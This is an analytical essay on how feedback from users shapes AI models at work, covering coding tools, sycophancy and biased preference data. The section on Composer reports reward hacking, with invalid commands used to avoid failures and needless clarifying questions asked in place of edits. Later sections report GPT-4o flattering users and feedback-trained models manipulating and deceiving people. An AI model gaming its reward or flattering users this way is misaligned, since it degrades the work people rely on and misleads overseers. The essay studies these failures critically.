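If feedback from use hardly changed a model, it would matter little who controlled the feedback. The next version of the insurer's software would write much the same letters whether or not the insurer shared its clerks' corrections. Most published figures on this effect come from programming tools, because a code editor can record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and whether the code was still there later.

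### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's AI agent, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions, which Cursor's terms allow when people leave Privacy Mode off. The training runs in a loop:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how programmers respond to its work.
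2. It gathers billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights in light of those rewards, and makes the change.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

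One round takes about five hours, so the reactions concern the version in training or one very close to it. Training on reactions to an older version makes Cursor more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress, so one programmer's reactions have very little effect in any round.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

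These gains are modest. Jackson and colleagues don't report starting rates, margins of error, or how many rounds of training produced the improvement. If the percentages are relative and 60 of every 100 edits survived before, a little over 61 would survive afterwards. Few programmers would notice that in a day's work, though small gains could add up if Cursor repeated the loop for months. The largest change was in speed, which is welcome but doesn't make the edits better.

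### Two ways Composer gamed the reward

Composer's mistakes are better evidence that the loop changes behaviour, because training twice taught it something Cursor didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model finds a way to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Composer opens files and runs programs by issuing commands. At first, Cursor threw away any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

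The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer to clarify the request. That is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too often, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

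Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in simulated tests, because people with work to finish are less forgiving. The argument is convincing for broken commands but less so for unnecessary questions, which a patient programmer may just answer. In both cases Cursor's staff decided what the model should have done, and users had no say in how Cursor scored their reactions.

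### The cost of an interruption

Cursor first used this method on Tab, an earlier model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and found it "highly effective". A model like Tab has to decide repeatedly whether to suggest anything, and the reward determines how readily it makes suggestions.

Take an invented example. A vendor gives the model 3 points when a programmer accepts a suggestion, takes away 1 point when the programmer rejects it, and gives 0 points when the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

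3p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

If an accepted suggestion earns 3 points and a rejected one loses 1, the expected score for making a suggestion is above zero only when the chance of acceptance is more than 25%. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion when the chance is 30% and to stay silent when it is 20%. At 30%, the programmer will reject seven suggestions in ten. If the vendor raises the penalty from 1 point to 3, the threshold rises to 50%. In general, if the reward for acceptance is a and the penalty for rejection is b, the threshold is b/(a + b).

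The vendor sets the penalty for everyone who uses the tool, choosing how much an unwanted interruption matters compared with a useful suggestion. Nothing about programming determines that choice. A programmer in the middle of a difficult function might want a threshold of 80%, while someone writing routine code might be happy with 20%.

The vendor also decides what counts as a rejection. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe a new Microsoft model in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* and count dismissed suggestions separately from ignored ones. In one test, programmers dismissed fewer than 2% of the new system's "ghost text" suggestions, which appear in line with the code, and about 5% of its other suggestions. If a vendor penalised only dismissals, its model's score would not fall when the model interrupted people who ignored it and kept typing.

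Fewer interruptions can also mean less help. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that, in tests, a filter that held back weak suggestions improved acceptance and cancellation rates but reduced the share of code the tool completed. A vendor could call either result an improvement, depending on what it wanted to sell. Gong and colleagues are adding a way to adapt their model to each programmer's preferences about the size and frequency of suggestions, which would give users some control over this tradeoff.

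### Learning from corrections

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, reports much larger effects than Cursor does. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the model behind its coding tool CodeBuddy on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually wrote. For each request, their system recorded the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer had moved on, it collected the code that now stood between them. A second model trimmed this to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters removed faulty code, passwords and personal data. CodeBuddy's model then learned to produce the trimmed code from the code as it stood at the time of the request.

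Over five months, the share of CodeBuddy's suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A tool can raise that figure by making fewer, safer suggestions, but CodeBuddy's share of all code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The team kept changing how it extracted and filtered the examples during those months, so the gain reflects those changes as well as the data.

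Programmers outside Tencent benefited too. Their acceptance rate was 25.0% with a version trained on conventional data and 37.6% with the version trained on corrections by Tencent's own staff. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to the two versions at random, so the size of the gain is less certain. But the result supports the clerks' fear that a model could carry their skill to other insurers.

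CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users inside the company, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set contained only 50,000 examples, about five per daily user. More data would probably have helped, since in a separate test on the programming language Python, the model's scores generally kept rising as the team increased the examples from 30,000 to 200,000.

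GitHub also credits data from Microsoft employees with raising Copilot's acceptance rates, but gives no figures. GitHub recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions for a model that suggests the next edit. GitHub's earlier data contained almost no cases in which the right choice was to leave the code unchanged. A smaller set of high-quality edits produced better models than a larger, less carefully selected set.

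This weakens the vendors' argument that they would lose too much data if they had to ask first, because a few thousand willing people may be able to supply enough good examples. However, the Python test suggests that a vendor with more examples would still have the better model, and some rare problems may turn up only in a very large collection.

Newer methods get more out of each piece of feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that receive one judgement from the user per task, then make further attempts while idle, without asking the user to rate those attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that learn from feedback while the model's weights stay fixed. An insurer could keep what its agents learn this way in its own account, where it would help only the insurer's clerks. But a supplier could also share it with other customers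 and truthfully say that it had not trained a model on anyone's data.

### When people reward the wrong thing

A programmer who corrects code has a reason to get it right because the code has to run, while a thumbs-up records only that somebody liked an answer.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

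The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because it changed several things at once, including the model's memory of past conversations, nobody can tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

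Users' approval also misled OpenAI before the launch. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users. If ratings have taught a model to please people, testing whether people like it is unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the launch, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

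In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) isolated the effect of users' approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million requests from real users.

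| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 110 | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 16% lower | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. When hearts were given the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Both versions Meta trained on hearts also asked too few follow-up questions, about half as many as the baseline, whereas Cursor's reward had taught Composer to ask too many.

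About one reply in a thousand received a heart, yet a reward built on those hearts changed how the model talked to everyone. The increase in hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which have little to do with office work. A claims clerk is unlikely to send the software a heart, but a manager who asks whether a doubtful refusal of a claim is justified may well rate "yes" higher than a list of problems with the refusal.

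*Position* (2026), which argues for models designed around people's well-being, treats flattery as a predictable result of rewarding approval. Simulations have produced problems worse than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found significantly more harmful behaviour in models trained to maximise simulated users' feedback. When the researchers gave these models a private space to reason, the reasoning mostly consisted of justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. The paper also explains that developers are drawn to this data because it costs them nothing and satisfied users come back.

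### Noise

Some feedback teaches a model very little. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched users' replies in two large collections of chatbot conversations for praise and complaints. Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised the chatbot for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

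The researchers then tested whether complaints could help identify the most useful conversations for training. They took conversations in which someone had complained, had a stronger model write new answers, and trained two smaller models on the results. For comparison, they did the same with conversations chosen at random. On a test of difficult requests from real users, training on the random conversations produced higher scores in all four comparisons, although three of the gaps were under one point.

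Results on that test were even worse when the stronger model read the complaint before writing its answer. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. On a test of short, simpler questions, the same approach usually helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess what people left unsaid may make it worse at following clear instructions. If so, one clerk's complaint that a letter was too long could make the software cut details that another clerk had specifically asked for.

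Acceptance is also a noisy signal. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who accepted suggestions tended to have accepted more in the past and to be using older versions of their editor. An acceptance therefore partly reflects the programmer's habits and software. Corrections can mislead too. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a temporary workaround.

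### Other ways to improve a model

Most of what a coding model can do comes from sources other than feedback from use, and none of these results proves that developers need that feedback. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments and built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes training Copilot's completion model on code from nearly 10 million repositories before any fine-tuning. OpenAI relied on paid contractors to judge InstructGPT's answers.

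Microsoft's new Copilot model gets its rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the code still compiles, and from an AI judge. The team had tried using fixed rules to pick training examples from recorded sessions, but this didn't improve the results, because a suggestion can be poor even if someone accepted it. Users still influenced the rewards indirectly, because the team revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds so that its verdicts better matched which suggestions programmers had accepted and dismissed.

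Some of the improvement users notice in a model comes from the software around it. Microsoft left the model unchanged but altered the editor so that suggestions people had ignored would not reappear in another form, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. That is several times larger than any change in users' reactions that Cursor reported, although the two companies measured different things.

The alternatives work less well for the clerk's job than for a programmer's. A computer can compile a program and run tests on it, but no automatic test can establish that a letter refusing to pay for a carpet is both correct and kind. A vendor could check the policy exclusion against a database, but it would need an AI judge or people who know the work to assess the tone.

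Dong and colleagues argue more broadly that the data is valuable because most expert knowledge remains "unpublished" in private workflows, and tools in daily use can capture it. They expect this to give companies with widely used products a lasting advantage. This is a developer's argument for collecting the data, but workers could use it equally well to support a claim to be paid for the data.

The vendor could instead hire experienced claims handlers to write and correct letters. That would cost more than collecting clerks' corrections, but the handlers would have agreed to the work. If training on their letters produced an equally good model, the vendor would lose little by not using the clerks' corrections.

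### A fair comparison

Comparing models trained with and without a workforce's records wouldn't show whether feedback from use was needed, because almost any relevant data might have helped. Han and colleagues came closer by changing only the weight on hearts, but even their baseline had learned from real users' requests. Their experiment isolates the effect of the hearts but doesn't measure how much users influenced the model in other ways.

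A claims-software vendor could start with four copies of the same model. It would leave one unchanged and train one on clerks' corrections, one on letters that paid experts wrote for the same requests, and one on synthetic letters scored by an AI judge. The three trained copies would get the same number of examples and the same computing power. The vendor would assign clerks to the copies at random and keep the rest of the software identical, since Microsoft's results show that a change in the editor can have a large effect.

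The vendor must measure success by something other than the reward it used in training. If it trained on edits and then counted edits, a lower count might show only that clerks found the letters easy to approve. It would be better to have experienced handlers compare letters without knowing which copy of the model wrote them, and to count the wrong policy exclusions that auditors found later. Asking users whether they notice an improvement is a weak test. When Microsoft surveyed employees using its new Copilot model, 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference in quality.

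The vendor should also retrain the second copy without one insurer's corrections, to measure what that insurer's workforce contributed. That contribution might be close to nothing even if all the insurers' corrections together made a large difference.

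## Whose preferences the model ends up with

When a contract excludes an insurer's letters from training, it also excludes the judgement of the insurer's clerks, so the vendor learns what a good letter looks like from everyone else. The finished model can therefore suit one group of workers better than another, even if the data rules are sensible and nobody intended that result.

Whose judgements reach a training run depends on who uses AI at work, whose plan is exempt, who opts out and who takes the time to rate responses. Leaving people out does no harm if they want the same things as the people included, so showing that some people are missing isn't enough to show harm.

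### The four filters

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports another survey in which 54% said they hadn't used it at work, so it is uncertain how many people do.

Leaders and people whose jobs can be done remotely are more likely than other staff to use AI at work. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reported from a February survey that, in organisations that provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use them at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of staff who manage nobody. At the end of 2025, Gallup found that 66% of people whose jobs can be done remotely used AI, compared with 32% of everyone else. Ordinary staff probably still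 supply most of the feedback, because they outnumber leaders in most offices.

People who dislike a tool may also stop using it. Nam and colleagues found that Google programmers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using software for many reasons. But if clerks stop using the claims software because its letters are curt, the vendor loses feedback from the people who mind curt letters most.

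Exemptions remove whole workplaces from the training data. GitHub exempts Business and Enterprise customers, as well as students and teachers with free Pro accounts, according to heise's *GitHub will train Copilot models with user data in the future*. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the company's no-training default to special versions of ChatGPT for healthcare, universities and teachers. So by default, training may include a hobbyist's preferences about summaries, but not those of a nurse using the hospital's account.

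Some of the people who could contribute then opt out. According to heise, users complained to GitHub that its setting applies to a whole account, not to individual projects. A programmer with one confidential project therefore has to share all their projects or none. Programmers who handle other people's confidential information are presumably more likely to opt out, and they may also be more careful in general, but GitHub has published no comparison of users who opt out with those who don't.

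Even fewer people give ratings. The Google programmers rated something in 2% of their conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes an AI system that satisfied people 34% of the time according to its ratings, and 83% of the time after a correction for who had rated it. The 83% is also an estimate, taken from an earlier publication on the same method, but a gap that large suggests that the people who give ratings poorly represent those who don't.

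Surveys and logs show who uses AI at work and how rarely people rate it, and the contracts show who is exempt. The claim that the missing workers want something different from a model is still an inference, because no published study has followed one workforce through all four filters and compared its preferences at each step.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people use the same AI editing tool. Some prefer cautious edits that change only incorrect words, and the rest prefer bold edits that rewrite the whole paragraph.

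| | Exempt enterprise plans | Individual plans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Prefer cautious edits | 420 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 540 (54%) |
| Reach the training data | 12 | 280 | 292 |
| Prefer caution, among those in the data | About 8 | 84 | About 92 (32%) |

The vendor can't train on enterprise users' ordinary sessions, but it can use the ratings that 2% of those users send. On the individual plans, 70% of users leave on the default setting that lets the vendor train on their sessions. Most of the workers prefer caution, but that preference makes up less than a third of the data.

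The exemption causes nearly all of this drop. The opt-outs change little because cautious and bold users leave at the same rate. If half the cautious people on individual plans had opted out, and enough bold users had stayed to keep the total at 280, cautious users' share of the data would have fallen further, to 23%.

The reward model turns these shares into scores. The equation given earlier for the clerk's letter, which converts a difference in scores into a probability, is called the Bradley–Terry model. Solved for the scores, it reads:

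r(cautious) − r(bold) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of comparisons in which people chose the cautious edit, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the vendor had heard from all 1,000 workers equally, p would be 0.54 and the difference would be +0.16, a slight preference for caution. With the data it has, p is 0.32 and the difference is −0.77, so the reward model reverses the majority's preference. Collecting more data in the same way would only make the vendor more confident in the wrong result.

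Training can then exaggerate the error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal result of standard training, which for two kinds of edit amounts to:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

The developer chooses β, which sets how hard training pushes the model towards high scores and away from its earlier behaviour. With β at 1, a model that makes cautious edits half the time would end up making them 54% of the time on the full data and 32% on the skewed data. With β at 5, the figures are 69% and 2%. At 2%, the model would almost never make cautious edits, although nearly a third of the people in the data wanted them.

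Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and a vendor that tested the new version on its enterprise customers might notice the problem before release.

### Whose preference a click expresses

The example so far has assumed that the data records each worker's preference. Now suppose the insurer judges its clerks by how many claims they close in a day. Late on a Friday, a clerk accepts a curt letter because rewriting it would mean leaving another claim until Monday. The software logs an acceptance, and a model trained on that data learns to favor curt letters.

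The clerk would have softened the letter given ten more minutes, so the log reflects the insurer's target, or perhaps just the time of day, rather than the clerk's preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some no preference at all. Standard training treats them all as stable preferences.

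An employer may reasonably want quick letters, since it pays for the software and its targets are part of the job. But if the vendor trains a shared model on those acceptances, clerks at another insurer, which would rather they took their time, get a model shaped by the first insurer's target. The caution of the enterprise workers in the example could also come from their employers, since large companies often make a colleague approve each change and small edits are approved more easily.

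When people rate a chat also matters. *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of consumer conversations, found that chats got more thumbs-up than average when the assistant might have led someone to a false belief or taken over a personal decision. Approval was well below average when people had evidently acted on the assistant's words, which they often regretted, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

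These conversations were personal rather than work-related, but a clerk's opinion of a letter could change in the same way after the policyholder phones to complain. A vendor that waited a week before asking for the rating would get fewer answers, but they would probably be better.

### What happens when a vendor pools everyone's choices

A reward model is normally trained on pairs of answers and a record of which one somebody chose. The data leaves out who chose, what their employer measures and how late it was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It proves that when a vendor pools choices without this context, a reward model with enough data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

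An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another of the available answers. With two answers, as in the invented example, the one chosen most of the time wins, but with three or more it can lose.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

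| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. Without green as an option, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. When a model drafts letters, the vendor's software generates the options, so the winner can depend on which drafts it happened to produce as well as on what clerks like. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding near-copies of a draft can change the scores of the others.

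The rule also rewards people for lying. If the three who like blue pretend to rank red last, red falls to four votes, green rises to five and blue wins with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI answers have the same incentive. One clerk couldn't achieve much this way, but an organised workforce might.

A vote also doesn't record how much somebody cares. In another of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students who mostly come from richer families. Most of them don't want to read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions the grants less. The majority is spared a few lines of reading, but a poorer student may miss out on money for college. At the insurer, the equivalent might be a plain-English explanation that most clerks delete but a few badly need because their policyholders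 struggle with the language.

More data of the same kind won't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to everyone from pooled choices alone. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two choices from each person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the group. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for comparing three answers instead of two.

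A vendor that protects clerks' privacy by collecting as little as possible about each one will find it harder to notice that some of them want something different. To use two choices from the same clerk together, the vendor needs a code such as "user 17" to link them, which also makes the clerk easier to identify. The time a clerk takes to choose can show how strongly they feel, but records of hesitation are among those workers have most reason to withhold.

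Defenders of the Borda count point out that it tends to favour an answer nearly everyone can accept over one that a narrow majority loves and the rest can't stand. An insurer may want that in a letter refusing to pay for a carpet. Critics reply that it leads to bland writing.

One alternative rule, the maximal lottery, picks the answer that beats every other answer head to head (blue, in the colour example) and varies its choice when no such answer exists. It would not help with the editing tool, because the data leaves out most of the cautious workers.

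A reward model can score one letter below another even when everybody prefers the first. It can't store a separate score for every possible letter, so it calculates scores from features the letters share, and fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can make this mistake, but the proof doesn't show that it happens often.

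### Whose views reward models reflect

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of different demographic groups. The closeness of the match varied by model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much the same across models. A group that one company's reward model matches poorly may therefore fare little better with another's. Because the pattern appears across models, it probably doesn't come from any single company's users.

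Reward models that score well on standard tests can still be biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but sentences that fitted stereotypes about gender and profession. When averaged, these opposite biases almost cancelled out, so the models looked neutral. A bias about professions could matter in an office, for example if software drafts references or sorts job applications.

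These studies found that reward models fit some people's views better than others'. They tested the models on survey and benchmark questions, so they can't show that workplace feedback caused the skew. Workplace feedback could add to the skew or partly correct it, depending on who supplies it.

### Raters, written rules and instructions

Developers also pay people to compare answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so they don't have to rely on users who choose to click a rating button. Paid raters judge whatever they are given, so their feedback doesn't depend on which plan they are on or whether they feel like rating.

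The people paid to judge AI output are not a cross-section of office workers, however. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 people in the United States who do this and similar work. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The union helped run the survey and wants to organise these workers, and 160 people may not represent the whole trade. But if the figures are roughly right, the people paid to judge AI tend to be poor, while those who regularly use it at work tend to be senior, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

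More than half of the raters who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A rater who has never handled an insurance claim and has three minutes to compare two letters about one may well choose the letter that sounds more confident.

Written rules also influence the model's preferences. *Who's in Charge?* notes that developers now often train on synthetic examples generated from a specification or constitution, a document describing how the model should behave, although human feedback remains central. A rule such as "change no more than the user asked" would push the editing tool back towards caution, regardless of the ratings.

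Someone still has to write the rule for combining people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself a way of combining them, and that someone has to use discretion when its principles conflict. If the developer publishes the constitution, outsiders can read it and object to a particular sentence, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model.

Customers can also correct the model themselves. The insurer's administrator could add a one-line standing instruction to make the smallest edit that fixes the problem, which might be enough for the 600 enterprise workers in the example. The insurer could also fine-tune a model on its own letters without sharing them with anyone else. Such corrections are the best answer to the worry about skew, because they let a workforce keep its data and still get the edits it likes.

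An instruction works only if someone notices that the default is wrong, and the administrator who writes it may be thinking of the insurer's targets rather than the clerks. People on individual plans can write instructions too, but many will keep the default, just as they do with data settings. An instruction also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If no nurse's corrections ever reached the training data, asking the model to write like a nurse may not help much.

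### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to give some people's feedback more weight. In the invented example, each of the 12 enterprise raters would count as 50 people, and each of the 280 individual users as about 1.4. On average, this would restore the preference for caution to its true share of 54%.

But with only 12 people representing 600, chance alone could easily put the estimate anywhere from about 38% to 70%, so the vendor might still conclude that most workers prefer bold edits. Reweighting also assumes that the 12 resemble the colleagues who didn't rate, which is doubtful if people mostly rate when they are annoyed.

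Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested a more careful version. Their method sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and then averages the results, weighting each topic by how common it really is. They simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best version of their method was off by 4 to 13.

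That version needed outside information about how often people click thumbs-up and how heavily complaints outnumber praise. Similar methods without this information still missed by 22 to 33 points. The method was also built to measure quality, not to choose training data. It has to sort every conversation by topic, including unrated ones, so a vendor would have to analyse the exempt customers' conversations to represent them fairly, and some of those customers would surely object.

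A vendor could also check whether raters disagree before averaging their judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each reply a range of scores instead of one. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Judging each reply by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

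If users of the editing tool gave bold edits a wide range of scores, the vendor would see that they disagree and could offer two settings instead of choosing one for everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

A representative panel avoids the filters because the developer chooses whom to ask. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and grouped the participants by age, ethnicity, location and politics. Participants earned £9 an hour, so at that rate an hour's work from 1,000 people costs £9,000. Experienced claims handlers would cost more, but a large developer could easily afford them.

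For workplace software, the panel would also need groups for occupation, seniority and type of employer, which that study's list doesn't include. Its members would judge other people's letters with no policyholder waiting, so they might miss things that only come up in real work. A panel is therefore better suited to checking a model's preferences than to supplying all of its training data. If the panel prefers cautious letters and the reward model scores bolder ones higher, the vendor can investigate that difference.

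A university, an industry body or a group of unions could also run a shared pool of feedback with public rules. It would hold the records and decide how much weight each occupation gets and how to combine people's votes. Workers would then have some say over choices that a vendor now makes alone. The pool's feedback would also be selective, because the people who join would be volunteers and insurers would be unlikely to contribute real claims files. It would probably have to start with invented cases and corrections of factual errors. A developer that already gets plenty of free feedback would need a reason to use the pool, such as customers who insist on it.

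Developers could more easily publish where their feedback comes from. OpenAI tells business customers that its models learn from public information on the internet, data from partners, and material that its researchers provide or generate. The list leaves out consumers' conversations, which OpenAI may also train on, and gives no proportions. A developer could publish how many people supplied its feedback, broken down by type of plan, occupation and country, without releasing any of the text. The editing tool's entry would list 292 people, 96% of them on individual plans. An enterprise customer who saw this would know to test the tool's edits before relying on them.
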